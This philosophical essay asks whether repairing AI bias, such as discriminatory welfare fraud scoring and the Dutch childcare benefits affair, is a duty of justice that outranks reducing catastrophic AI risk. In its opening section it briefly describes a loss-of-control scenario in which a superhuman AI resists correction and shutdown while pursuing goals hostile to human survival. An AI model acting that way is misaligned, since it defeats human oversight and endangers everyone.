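# Duties of justice and duties of beneficence in weighing AI bias against catastrophic AI risk

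## The argument that present injustice comes first

Philosophers distinguish duties of justice, which are duties to give people what they are due, from duties of beneficence, which are duties to do good for others whether or not they have a right to it. The distinction bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have to choose which AI problems to spend money on. Suppose a government has 50 million euros left in its AI budget. Its welfare office uses software that scores benefit claims for possible fraud, and the software wrongly flags claimants from immigrant families far more often than other claimants. Those families lose their payments during the investigation, and some have fallen into debt. The government has enough money for only one of two projects. The first is to switch off the software, reopen old cases and compensate the families. The second is to fund a laboratory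 that tests the most powerful AI systems for the ability to cause a mass-casualty disaster, which would slightly lower the chance of one.

The welfare software is a case of AI bias, which means systematic differences in how an AI system treats people of different groups or in how often it makes mistakes about them. Bias also occurs outside welfare. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) cite a preliminary study in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on the patient's race, ethnicity or gender. They describe similar problems in policing, sentencing, hiring and college admissions.

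The laboratory works on a tail risk, an extremely severe outcome whose probability is low or disputed. For example, a small group might use AI to design an unusually deadly pathogen and release it, killing millions. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss this route in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As an early warning, they cite researchers who showed that a system built to find therapeutic molecules could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

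Extinction risk, the chance that humanity dies out, is the extreme case. The usual example is loss of control, in which an AI system far more capable than people pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival, resists every attempt to correct it or shut it down, and succeeds. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Popular Science). Much of the literature prefers the term "existential risk", which strictly also covers disasters that leave survivors with permanently and drastically reduced prospects. Swoboda and colleagues use it to mean extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction.

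If the government considered only the size of the benefits, it might well fund the laboratory. Suppose (the figure is invented) that the laboratory would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting later generations. Repairing the benefits system might help 20,000 families, few of whom would have died without it. Someone who thinks the government should repair the system anyway needs a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. The obvious one is justice, since the government has wronged these families and owes them something, whereas funding the laboratory would be a good deed.

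### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this.

1. Biased AI systems now in use do people an injustice, so stopping them and repairing the damage is a duty of justice.
2. Reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe is a duty of beneficence.
3. Duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence, which is to say that it takes more to outweigh them.
4. The two duties compete for the same resources.
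5. So ending and repairing AI bias comes first.

Premise 1 requires both stopping the wrong and rectifying it, which means undoing or compensating for what has already been done. Switching the software off stops the wrong, but the families still have their debts, and rectification requires clearing them. The idea of rectification goes back to Aristotle, who used the term "corrective justice" for the part of justice that makes good unjust gains and losses. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies it directly to damage from automated decisions.

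Premise 2 looks natural partly because people who care about the far future have often described their concern as a matter of beneficence. Much of the philosophical case for reducing extinction risk comes from longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Floris (2026) observes that philosophers have mostly discussed longtermism within a framework where what counts is bringing about the best state of affairs, so that people today have an "undirected duty to do good" for those who come later. An undirected duty is one that nobody in particular can demand. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, also note that longtermists often rely on "beneficence-based" reasoning. Hostile critics use similar language. Crary (2026) complains that longtermism presents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with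 human intelligence in all or most domains, as humanity's most important philanthropic project. Crary is objecting to building AGI more than to preventing disaster, but the word "philanthropic" reflects the thought behind premise 2, that concern for the far future is like charity, where donors choose their causes, rather than like a debt owed to a particular creditor.

Political philosophers have long taken something like premise 3 for granted. John Rawls called justice "the first virtue of social institutions". Barrett (2022), in *Social Beneficence*, describes the priority of justice over beneficence as a background assumption of much contemporary work and disputes it with a case very like the one above. A government can compensate citizens who have inherited claims from unjustly deprived ancestors, or it can fund institutions that do vastly more good for people who have no such claims.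 Barrett says that calling the compensation "justice" doesn't settle the matter, but doesn't say that the larger benefit obviously wins. Others find the priority of justice more persuasive. *Longtermism and its limits* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, raises the possibility that favouring the near term reflects respect for rights or a concern for fairness, rather than merely a prejudice about time, as longtermists believe.

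Whether the conclusion follows from premise 3 depends on what "more stringent" means. If it means that duties of justice take priority whatever is at stake, the conclusion follows, but that is a very strong claim to make about every duty of justice, including small ones. If it means that they usually take priority, the conclusion follows only if a choice involving the survival of humanity is one of the usual cases, which the argument doesn't show.

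The conclusion is fairly modest. It ranks the two tasks but does not imply that the lower one is worthless. A government could accept all five steps, repair its benefits system, and then spend whatever was left on the laboratory.

### Who comes near it

The five steps are a reconstruction. Three published texts come near the argument, but each asserts only some of the premises, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to their authors. Swoboda and colleagues likewise present the arguments they reconstruct from newspaper interviews and opinion pieces as plausible lines of thought that no named person necessarily endorses in full.

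The earliest text, dated 31 March 2023, is a reply to an open letter published that month by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and it cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer, in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, reproduced their list of harms: the exploitation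 of workers and "massive data theft", synthetic media that reproduces systems of oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

This is close to premise 1, though bias is only one part of it. Exploitation and theft are things people do to other people, and the four wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders" (quoted in Axbom 2023). Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The four's closing lines, quoted in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (Coldewey 2023), also come close to the conclusion, directing concern away from imaginary "powerful digital minds" and towards "very real and very present exploitative practices".

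The four do not state premises 2 and 3. They never classify preventing catastrophe as beneficence or call it the weaker duty. They regard the danger as hypothetical, even as fantasy, so they have no reason to rank the duty to prevent it against other duties.

Jecker and colleagues, five ethicists writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, come closer to supporting premise 2. They contrast longtermists with abolitionists and feminists, who responded to the injustices of their own time and place. Longtermists hope to save people in the distant future from never being born, but Jecker and colleagues argue that people who never exist "are not wronged by never having existed". If failing to prevent extinction wrongs nobody, then preventing it looks like beneficence. But this argument leaves out everyone alive whom the catastrophe would kill, and they seem to have the most obvious complaint.

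The paper gives mixed support to the other premises. It lists algorithmic bias among serious harms happening now and calls for the move to a more AI-centred society to be fair to historically disadvantaged groups. This is premise 1, with more emphasis on future fairness than on repair. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short companion piece, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues call for a focus "not just on AI safety but on AI justice". They worry that longtermism can license sacrificing present people's rights to prevent a prophesied extinction, which suggests premise 3 without stating it. They assert premise 4 at least for attention, since they think headlines about extinction divert it from immediate threats. But they don't draw the argument's conclusion, and instead propose taking existential risk seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns", without ranking them.

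The third text, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), comes nearest to the whole argument. It is a position paper published in September 2025 by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated decisions. It counts algorithmic discrimination among present harms and treats such harms as a matter of rights, which fits premise 1. It defines effective altruism, a movement with close ties to longtermism, as an evidence-based approach "in matters of beneficence". This supports premise 2 only indirectly, because it describes how a movement thinks and leaves open what kind of duty preventing catastrophe is.

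They are firmer on premise 3. They object to arithmetic like that in the example above, in which even a 1% chance of affecting a practically endless line of future generations outweighs anything that matters only now, including human rights. They cite moral views on which violations of basic rights "cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere", and they add in a note that this holds at least if rights work as side constraints, that is, as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results. They also assert premise 4, saying that putting numbers on speculative disasters "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". After praising the work of building accountability, sharing power and protecting rights, they write, "This is where our attention belongs."

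Even this match is imperfect, because AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects to making AGI the sole focus of debate. One idea in the paper also counts against premise 4. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to coordinate, and therefore unable to deal with existential threats. If that is right, some of the money spent on protecting rights also helps protect against catastrophe, so the government's choice between the two is less stark than it seemed.

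### Two arguments it is easily confused with

Critics of the focus on catastrophe often combine the appeal to justice with other arguments, which makes it hard to tell which argument their conclusion depends on.

One of these is that an AI catastrophe is too improbable to matter. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker dismissing existential risk from AI as a ghost story, and concedes that if Whittaker were right there would be a strong case for spending the money elsewhere. A more cautious version appears in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026): doubts about how likely speculative threats are may make causes such as poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. Both versions depend on the odds. Had everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 10%, the improbability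 argument would be finished, while somebody who relied on the five steps could accept the figure and still say that the government must pay its debts first. (They would find premise 3 harder to defend, admittedly.)

The other claim is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harm. In September 2026, after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had called for slower AI development, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning behind such complaints. Talk of existential risk is supposed to feed hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies turn discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for systems that don't yet exist,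 all of which draws effort away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find these causal claims largely unsupported.

The distraction argument and the argument from justice overlap at premise 4. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses the phrase "deferred justice" for a situation in which equity has to wait until someone has neutralised speculative future risks, and the phrase fits both arguments. Still, one argument can hold without the other. Häggström points out that attention to one field might enlarge the total available for both. Even then, a single ministry with a fixed budget would have to divide it between them. And if talk of catastrophe did crowd out work on bias, that alone wouldn't show that the crowding out was wrong. Showing that would require something like premises 1 to 3.

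Neither of these neighbouring arguments addresses the most direct reply, which challenges premise 2. If companies that build powerful AI expose everyone to a risk of death, those people may also have a claim of justice, and the government would then be choosing between two duties of justice. Whether the argument succeeds depends on eight questions, best taken in order. What distinguishes a duty of justice from a duty of beneficence? When does a biased system do someone an injustice, and what would repair it? Does anyone have a right that others prevent a catastrophe? Does exposing someone to a risk wrong them even if the harm never occurs? Do AI developers wrong the public in this way? Does justice outweigh beneficence when so much is at stake? Who owes each duty, and where do the two actually draw on the same resources? If both claims are claims of justice, how should anyone choose between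 them?

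## How duties of justice differ from duties of beneficence

Defining justice as giving people what they are due doesn't distinguish it from the rest of morality. Suppose you promise to call a friend about going to the cinema and to repay money the friend lent you. You owe the friend both the call and the money, but only the debt looks like a matter of justice. Gilabert (2016) gives this example in *Justice and Beneficence* and finds that philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. Some say that a duty of justice corresponds to a right, or that you owe it to a particular person. Others say that it is perfect rather than imperfect, that other people may enforce it, that it forbids harm while beneficence requires help, or that it applies to institutions rather than individuals.

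Three cases help compare these proposals. A passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could safely wade in to help, ruining only a suit. A builder takes a deposit to mend a roof and never comes back. A landlord refuses to let a flat to someone who can easily pay the rent, because of the applicant's ethnicity. Nearly everyone would call the builder and the landlord unjust. The pond case is harder to classify. Peter Singer, who made it famous in 1972, used it to argue for a duty of beneficence towards the global poor, yet a passer-by who walked on would do something far worse than the builder did.

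### A right, and the person who holds it

John Stuart Mill (1861) gives the classic statement of the link between justice and rights in *On the Connexion Between Justice and Utility*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He considers conduct that people call unjust, such as taking someone's property, breaking faith, and showing favour where it has no place. In each case he finds "a wrong done, and some assignable person who is wronged". An assignable person is one you could in principle pick out. Justice covers what such a person can claim from us as a right. Nobody has a right to our generosity, he thinks, because we aren't bound to be generous to anyone in particular.

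In *Justice and Assistance*, Valentini (2009) gives the example of Jane and John, who sponsor several poor children abroad. The children may have had a right to care from their parents or their government, but not from Jane and John, who could have given the money to a charity instead without violating anybody's rights.

Philosophers now often put Mill's point in terms of directed duties. A directed duty is one you owe to a particular person, so breaking it wrongs that person and gives them a complaint, an objection they can raise on their own behalf. That person need not be the one who benefits. If you promise a neighbour that you will visit her father, you owe the visit to her. The builder's customer has a complaint. Other people in the street may think badly of the builder, but the builder hasn't wronged them.

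The landlord's case is less straightforward because no applicant had a right to the flat. The applicant did, however, have a right that ethnicity not count in the decision. Mill observes that nobody thinks it unjust to prefer one person to another as a friend, but that someone choosing among candidates for a government post should consider only the public interest. Letting a flat to a stranger seems more like filling a post than choosing a friend.

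Not every right creates a duty of justice. Your friend may have a right that you turn up at the cinema as agreed, but Gilabert doubts that anyone could justifiably enforce it, and so doesn't count it as a matter of justice. People who accept Mill's definition can also disagree about whether justice requires rescuing the child in the pond. The passer-by has to help this particular child now, and the child is as easy to identify as the builder's customer. Barrett, citing Cécile Fabre, mentions the view that the child has a right to rescue. If so, Mill's definition makes rescue a duty of justice, although most people would give it as a standard example of beneficence. Mill's own account of rights doesn't rule this out. He says that a person has a right to something when society ought to defend their possession of it, and that the reason is general utility, above all everybody's need for security.

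Mill also considers the view that "mankind generally, though not any given individual" has a right to all the good we can do. He replies that this turns all beneficence into a debt and abolishes the distinction between beneficence and justice. His reply bears on AI because people sometimes speak of humanity's right to survive. On Mill's terms, this is a claim of justice only if particular individuals have a right to protection.

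### Perfect and imperfect duties

A perfect duty must be met on every occasion, while an imperfect duty leaves you latitude about when, how and for whom to act. Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, traces the terms to an earlier use by Hugo Grotius, who wrote in 1625 of perfect and imperfect rights. A perfect right included permission to use force. With an imperfect right, others owed you something but you couldn't use force to get it.

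Latitude is prominent in Kant's *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797). Kant argues that we all want help from others when we need it, and that we can consistently want everyone to follow this policy only if we also make other people's happiness one of our own aims. But a policy of giving up one's own real needs for the happiness of others would defeat itself if everyone adopted it. So the duty has a limit, and no principle can determine exactly where it lies. Morality therefore requires the policy of helping others rather than particular acts, and leaves open how much each person should do. Kant adds that latitude lets us limit one duty by another, as when care for one's parents limits what one does for strangers, but doesn't let us make exceptions to a duty.

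Kant also used the distinction in other ways. Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, counts twelve, not all consistent with one another. Some concern rights or coercion, and one contrasts omitting an action with performing one. A writer who calls a duty perfect may therefore be relying on one of the other proposed marks of justice without saying so.

The duties in the contract and landlord cases look perfect if we judge only by latitude, meaning how much choice a duty leaves about how to fulfil it, though every duty leaves some. Schroeder reports Michael Stocker's point that someone who owes Mary 500 dollars can pay with a cheque or a hundred five-dollar bills, and with either hand. The landlord may choose among applicants on many grounds, but never on the one at issue.

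The drowning child shows that a duty commonly classed as beneficence can also be perfect. Schroeder compares ruining a 250-dollar suit to save the child with sending 250 dollars to Oxfam to help one of many starving people. Most people think you must make the rescue, whereas you needn't send Oxfam every spare 250 dollars. The standard analysis is that beneficence, which is usually imperfect, becomes perfect in a rescue. (Schroeder allows that one could also call the duty imperfect and say that it happens to leave no latitude here.)

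Gilabert argues for the converse, that some duties of justice are imperfect. For example, a right to health care gives a government a perfect duty never to exclude people from an existing health programme because of their race. It also gives the government an imperfect duty to create programmes that people need and don't yet have, since it can't create them all at once and has to choose among them. Similarly, John Rawls held that individuals have a natural duty of justice to help reform unjust institutions, and nobody can say exactly how much each person must do. Valentini agrees about this example. People who benefit from an unfair society still owe the others reform, even if it is practically impossible to work out each person's share.

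A duty can be both imperfect and directed, though if you may choose whom to help, it is hard to see whom you wrong by helping someone else. Gilabert imagines Gillian, who has to help some of three destitute people and may decide which. None of them can insist on being chosen, but each can insist that Gillian consider them, and Gillian wrongs them by not considering them or by helping nobody. This is a weaker claim than that of the builder's customer, who can insist on a roof.

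### Enforcement

Kant says that others may compel you to do what justice requires, whereas a duty of virtue, such as beneficence, rests on "free self-constraint". Others can force you to act in ways that serve their aims, but they can't force you to have an aim, because only you can adopt it. Beneficence consists in adopting other people's happiness as an aim, so nobody can force you into it. Wood (2009) attributes to Kant the stronger claim that enforcing an ethical duty violates the right of the person coerced.

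The argument about aims doesn't show that a state wrongs people by taxing them for famine relief. In *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant grants that a legislator can command outward actions that encourage the right intention, though not the intention itself. A state can collect the tax from people who feel nothing for the hungry, even though it can't make them benevolent.

Mill holds that enforceability does not distinguish justice from beneficence, because both are duties and any duty "may be exacted from a person, as one exacts a debt", whether by law, public opinion or the person's own conscience. In his view, enforceability separates duties from acts that are merely admirable.

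Allen Buchanan's "Justice and Charity" (1987) gives a more specific reason, in a passage that Barrett quotes. It concerns collective goods, such as clean air, energy conservation and national defence, which need contributions from many people. Voluntary contributions can fall short because some people free-ride, or because people who would happily contribute their share aren't confident that others will. Buchanan argues that compulsion solves both problems and, when the good is extremely important, seems justified whether or not anyone has a moral right to the good. If so, a state may enforce some duties that aren't duties of justice.

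Gilabert doubts the examples, since people may well have rights to clean air and national defence, but accepts the conclusion based on others, such as taxes for opera houses. Barrett sees no reason to restrict the conclusion to goods that also benefit the contributor. One might reply to Buchanan that a public body could reduce the need for compulsion by publishing who gives what, which would reassure willing contributors. But this would do little about people who intend to free ride.

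Some duties of justice would also be unwise to enforce. Gilabert mentions racist speech, which someone can believe justice forbids while still thinking that the state shouldn't police how people talk. In Barrett's example, an adult giving presents to a group of children ought to share them out fairly, but nobody should call the police if the adult doesn't.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may enforce the rescue. Valentini imagines two bystanders at the pond, Max, who can't swim, and Jack, who can. Valentini thinks Max may force Jack to save the child, but that doing so mildly wrongs Jack and Max owes him an apology. Jessica Flanigan, whose view Barrett reports, likewise thinks that if you force someone into the water, you should pay their dry-cleaning bill. Christian Barry and Emily McTernan answer that you owe neither to a person who saw the child and refused to help, and that,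 if anything, that person owes you something for your trouble. Their answer seems right for a bystander who understood the danger. But we can't tell from it whether the rescue was a duty of justice, because duties of beneficence might be enforceable too.

On Valentini's view, a duty is enforceable if forcing people to fulfil it wouldn't be wrong in principle, even if nobody actually does so. Valentini describes hospital staff who refuse to treat members of a minority while the health authorities ignore it. The patients suffer an obvious injustice, and although nobody forces the staff to treat them, doing so wouldn't be wrong in principle.

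### Harm and help

Another proposal is that justice consists of negative duties not to deprive or injure people, while beneficence consists of positive duties to provide for them. Mill comes close to this when he says that the rules against hurting one another make up the main part of justice, though he also counts wrongly withholding what someone is due as a hurt. Valentini derives both kinds of duty from equal respect for people as agents who choose and pursue their own ends. Harming people interferes with their agency, so respect forbids it. Misfortune can damage agency too, so respect also requires us to help, provided that the burden on us isn't too great.

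On this test, the passer-by's duty is one of beneficence, since the passer-by did not cause the child's danger. The contract is harder to classify, because it requires the builder to act by mending the roof. Defenders of the test count the builder's duty as one of justice by saying that breaking a contract violates a negative duty.

The landlord is a harder case. He takes nothing from the applicant, who is no worse off than if the flat had never existed. He harms the applicant only if the refusal leaves them worse off than some baseline they were entitled to. If applicants are entitled to be considered on the same terms as everyone else, he has done harm, but not if they are entitled only to keep what they already have. Valentini accepts that rival theories of justice will choose different baselines. But then we have to know what people are entitled to before we can say who has harmed them,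 so we can't work out what justice requires from harm alone.

Gilabert objects to making the test a matter of definition. People who think Warren Buffett has a duty of justice to contribute to the subsistence of the destitute may be mistaken, but they aren't misusing the word "justice". If a libertarian says that this duty is one of beneficence by definition, they can reject the definition, or accept it and deny that justice is always more important. Gilabert accepts that a negative duty is normally weightier than a positive duty about the same thing. For example, it is worse to bar destitute children from school than to fail to help pay for their schooling. But the duty to help pay may be weighty enough to count as a duty of justice and to justify a tax.

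### Institutions

Barrett describes a common assumption that justice is a virtue of institutions and beneficence a virtue of persons. Gilabert, following G. A. Cohen, challenges the first half by comparing two societies with the same coercive institutions, only one of which has a racist culture. The racist society is less just, although its laws are no worse. A landlord there who turned people away because of their ethnicity would contribute to that injustice even if no law forbade it. Barrett challenges the second half by arguing that institutions can promote people's welfare and that we can judge them by how well they do it. Anyone who insists that justice is the only standard for institutions still has to say whether justice includes promoting welfare.

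A related proposal confines distributive justice to people who already share a state or an economy. Gilabert rejects this too, because it would then be a misuse of words to say that people have a human right against severe poverty wherever they live.

The six marks sort the three cases differently:

| Proposed mark of justice | Rescuing the child | Keeping the contract | Not refusing a tenant for their ethnicity |
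|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponds to a right | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Owed to a particular person | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect | Yes, on the usual view | Yes | Yes |
| Enforceable in principle | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Forbids harm | No | Indirectly | Depends on the baseline |
| Applies to institutions | No | No, though courts uphold it | No, though the law may forbid it |

### Valentini's and Gilabert's own accounts

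According to Valentini, principles of justice determine what each person is entitled to, so that everyone can pursue a plan of life. Under principles of assistance, Valentini's term for beneficence, we should help people in need with resources that are rightfully ours. Suppose a young musician owns nothing valuable except an old piano. She has no duty to sell it and give away the money, even if that would save several children from starvation. But if she can repay a debt only by selling the piano, she has a duty to sell it. She might be justified in not selling, for instance if she had a family to feed, but she would still owe the money, and perhaps compensation for the delay.

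Barrett gives a counterexample to the idea that people can be beneficent only with what is their own. In it, someone hacks into a billionaire's bank account, takes the money meant for a yacht and gives it to effective charities. This may be unjust and may be wrong, but it would be odd to deny that the gift was beneficent.

On Valentini's account, "whenever there is an injustice, there must also be a perpetrator", and a natural disaster can't be one. If a boy called Charlie is drowning in a pond, a passer-by has the same duty to help whether he fell in or his friend Johnny pushed him. But if Johnny pushed him, Johnny has a stricter duty to help because he caused the danger. People can also be connected through institutions, so those who support an unfair system and gain from it owe something to those it disadvantages, even if they have never met.

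In *Justice, Charity, and Disaster Relief*, Valentini notes that everybody accepts a duty to help victims of earthquakes and hurricanes, but some call it a duty of justice and others a duty of charity. In *Social Samaritan Justice*, Valentini considers when needy fellow citizens have a right to assistance, and rejects the common view that a state may force people to give money but not immediate physical help.

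Gilabert's account is broader. Duties of justice are duties to preserve or promote people's access to important goods or conditions to which they are entitled, where there is at least an initial case for enforcement. Whether anyone should enforce them depends on whether enforcement would work and whether its burdens would be reasonable. Gilabert offers this as a proposal about how best to use the term "justice", not as a report of how people use it or as an arbitrary definition. Gilabert says a good proposal should explain why justice is so demanding, be reasonably definite, leave room for real disagreements instead of settling them by definition, help people criticise existing institutions, and clarify practical disputes.

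Gilabert and Valentini disagree about whether hardship to the person who bears a duty of justice can change the duty itself. Valentini thinks hardship can excuse someone from carrying out the duty but can't remove it. Gilabert thinks justice has to take account of the person who bears the duty as well as the person it is owed to. For example, Federico has a debt due tomorrow, and his only chance of paying it is to sell everything he has, including his home, and gamble the proceeds in a casino tonight. On this view, it would be unreasonable to demand that of him, and his circumstances may justify reducing, delaying or cancelling the debt.

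They also disagree about strangers. On Gilabert's account, the passer-by can owe the child a rescue as a matter of justice, because the child's need is urgent and the burden of helping is small, even though the passer-by did nothing to cause the danger. Gilabert wants this result for a practical reason. If urgent help counts as beneficence, officials in rich countries can say that it must wait until they meet the more stringent demands of justice. The argument for addressing AI bias before catastrophic AI risk has the same structure.

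### What the argument about AI needs

In the earlier example, a government can either compensate the families its welfare software wrongly flagged or pay for a laboratory to test powerful AI systems. The argument requires a test that classifies compensating the families as a duty of justice and funding the laboratory as a duty of beneficence.

Enforceability does not distinguish duties of justice from duties of beneficence. A lower chance of catastrophe is a collective good, like national defence. Everyone benefits whether or not they have paid, so everyone has a reason to leave the cost to others. On Buchanan's reasoning, the government could therefore tax people for the laboratory even if nobody had a right to it. The government may also tax people to compensate the families, so its power to tax doesn't show which of the two is a matter of justice.

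Neither latitude nor the involvement of institutions distinguishes duties of justice from duties of beneficence. A government whose welfare office uses biased software has no latitude about whether to stop treating people unjustly, but it has plenty about repair, such as which files to reopen first and whether to cancel debts or pay cash. A statute could also impose a perfect duty, one without latitude, to test every powerful AI system before its release. Public institutions would carry out both the repair and the testing. The contrast between harm and help comes closer, since switching off the software stops a harm. But compensation is a kind of help, and it is more than a kindness because the welfare office caused the loss.

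Two conditions remain: there must be an identifiable person who is wronged, and the party with the duty must have some connection with the wrong. The families' case appears to meet both, since their names are in the files and the welfare office stopped their payments. A charity that paid off their debts would be acting from beneficence, because it had no part in what happened. It remains to show that the office treated them unjustly and didn't merely make mistakes about them.

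The second condition causes trouble for the claim that preventing a catastrophe is only beneficence. Gilabert's account doesn't include it. If a claim of justice can require only an urgent interest and a way to protect it without too great a burden, people who might die in an AI catastrophe may have such a claim too. The argument is therefore easier to defend on Valentini's 2009 account, which requires a perpetrator. On that account, protecting people from an asteroid would be assistance. But people would have built the system that caused an AI catastrophe. A government that didn't help build such systems might be in the position of the passer-by at the pond, while the companies that build them look more like Johnny. Unlike Johnny, though, the companies have not yet put anyone in the water, and they may never do so.

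## When biased AI does people an injustice, and what repair requires

Premise 1 of the argument moves from AI bias, which is a statistical difference between groups, to injustice, which on most of the accounts above is something done to a person. That step needs a justification. Britain's welfare department, for example, uses a model to score almost a million requests a year for advance payments of a benefit called Universal Credit. Computer Weekly quotes the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which obtained internal documents, as saying that the model "displays consistent, statistically significant bias". We can't tell from this alone whether the department has wronged any claimants, or which ones, because that depends on what happened to the people the model flagged.

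### From a group difference to a wrong

Some differences in how software treats groups arguably do nobody an injustice. Suppose a health service uses software to choose whom to invite for a free, optional scan for an eye disease. In one ethnic group 8% of adults have the disease, and in another 4%. In both groups the software invites 90% of the people who have it and 5% of the people who don't. It will then invite 11.8% of the first group and 8.4% of the second. These rates differ only because the disease is more common in the first group. A person with the disease is equally likely to be invited in either group, a person without it is equally likely to be invited unnecessarily, and anyone can decline.

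It still looks unfair that an invitation is better evidence of illness in the first group, where 61% of the people invited have the disease, than in the second, where 43% do. But when a condition is more common in one group, no designer can give an imperfect test the same error rates in both groups and also make its positive results equally reliable in both. The dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend, involves a similar conflict. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, objects that its false alarms more often concern black people and its misses more often concern white people. The owner of COMPAS rejects many of these criticisms, and Susienka grants that much depends on which conception of fairness one applies. Since almost any system will show a disparity on some measure, a disparity can't by itself be the injustice.

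Gabriel (2022) defends a more demanding standard in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applying John Rawls's theory of justice to AI systems that help decide who gets welfare, loans, bail or jobs, because such systems shape people's life prospects. Rawls thought that people of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class. Gabriel infers that these systems may need to counteract existing social bias as well as avoid adding to it. On this view, a hiring system that faithfully reproduced the effects of bad schools might be unjust, though the eye scan still would not be. But the injustice would lie mainly in the schools, and the applicant's complaint would be against society at least as much as against the employer.

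If we replace the scan with a fraud investigation that stops a family's income, a false alarm harms the family, and it could make several complaints. The simplest is that it was entitled to the money and the office withheld it. A family from the majority could make the same complaint, because it has nothing to do with groups.

Discrimination is a different complaint, because it concerns the reasons for a decision and can be valid even if the decision was correct. Suppose the office checks only immigrants' claims and finds a real mistake in one. That claimant has to pay the money back, but can still object that the office picked them out for a reason that shouldn't have counted. Deleting nationality from the data may not help, because a seemingly neutral feature that is correlated with nationality or ethnicity, such as a postcode, can stand in for it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines*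 (2021) calls such a feature a "proxy".

Error is harder to classify, since every office makes mistakes, however careful it is. If it takes reasonable care and corrects a mistake promptly, the claimant has had bad luck and perhaps a small claim for expenses. The mistake becomes a wrong when the office could have avoided it, or learns of it and leaves it alone. Claimants also need some way to contest a decision. Gabriel argues that citizens are entitled to an explanation from the institutions that shape their lives, and that those who build and use AI systems there have a duty to test them beforehand and explain in plain language how they perform. A claimant who can't find out why the office stopped a payment can't show that it was mistaken. (A higher error rate also exposes people whom the software never flags to a greater risk, but whether that wrongs them depends on whether a mere risk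 can.)

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands made all of these complaints. The Dutch tax authority pays a childcare benefit to about 583,000 households, according to the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and claims back what it believes it has overpaid. It used a model to score how likely applications were to be inaccurate, and DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, most of whom had low incomes and a disproportionate number of whom were from ethnic minorities. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that in 2018 the authority still held records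 of 1.4 million people's second nationalities, which it should have deleted in 2014, and that the regulator called this practice "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper".

The authority also left known errors uncorrected. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser there, wrote a memo saying that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set the advice aside, and the authority kept recovering money from parents. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the repair.

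The model was not to blame for everything. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter in which Palmen answers questions from parliament, lists five signs that the authority had prejudged a parent: stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanding too many documents, running a "zero tolerance" investigation, failing to ask for a missing document, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Neither software nor nationality appears on the list. A parent can therefore count as a victim even if no algorithm was involved, and the official figures for the repair don't separate victims of bias from victims of harsh administration.

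There was never much doubt about who was answerable. The cabinet resigned in early 2021, and later that year the regulator fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million, as recorded in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The state accepted that it had to compensate the parents. By the end of 2025 about 69,600 parents had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 as victims, paying them an average of about €40,400, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, according to the government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Only about a quarter of that, €1.7 billion, was basic compensation, and the rest paid for things such as the victims' debts, help from their municipalities and running the scheme.

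### Robodebt

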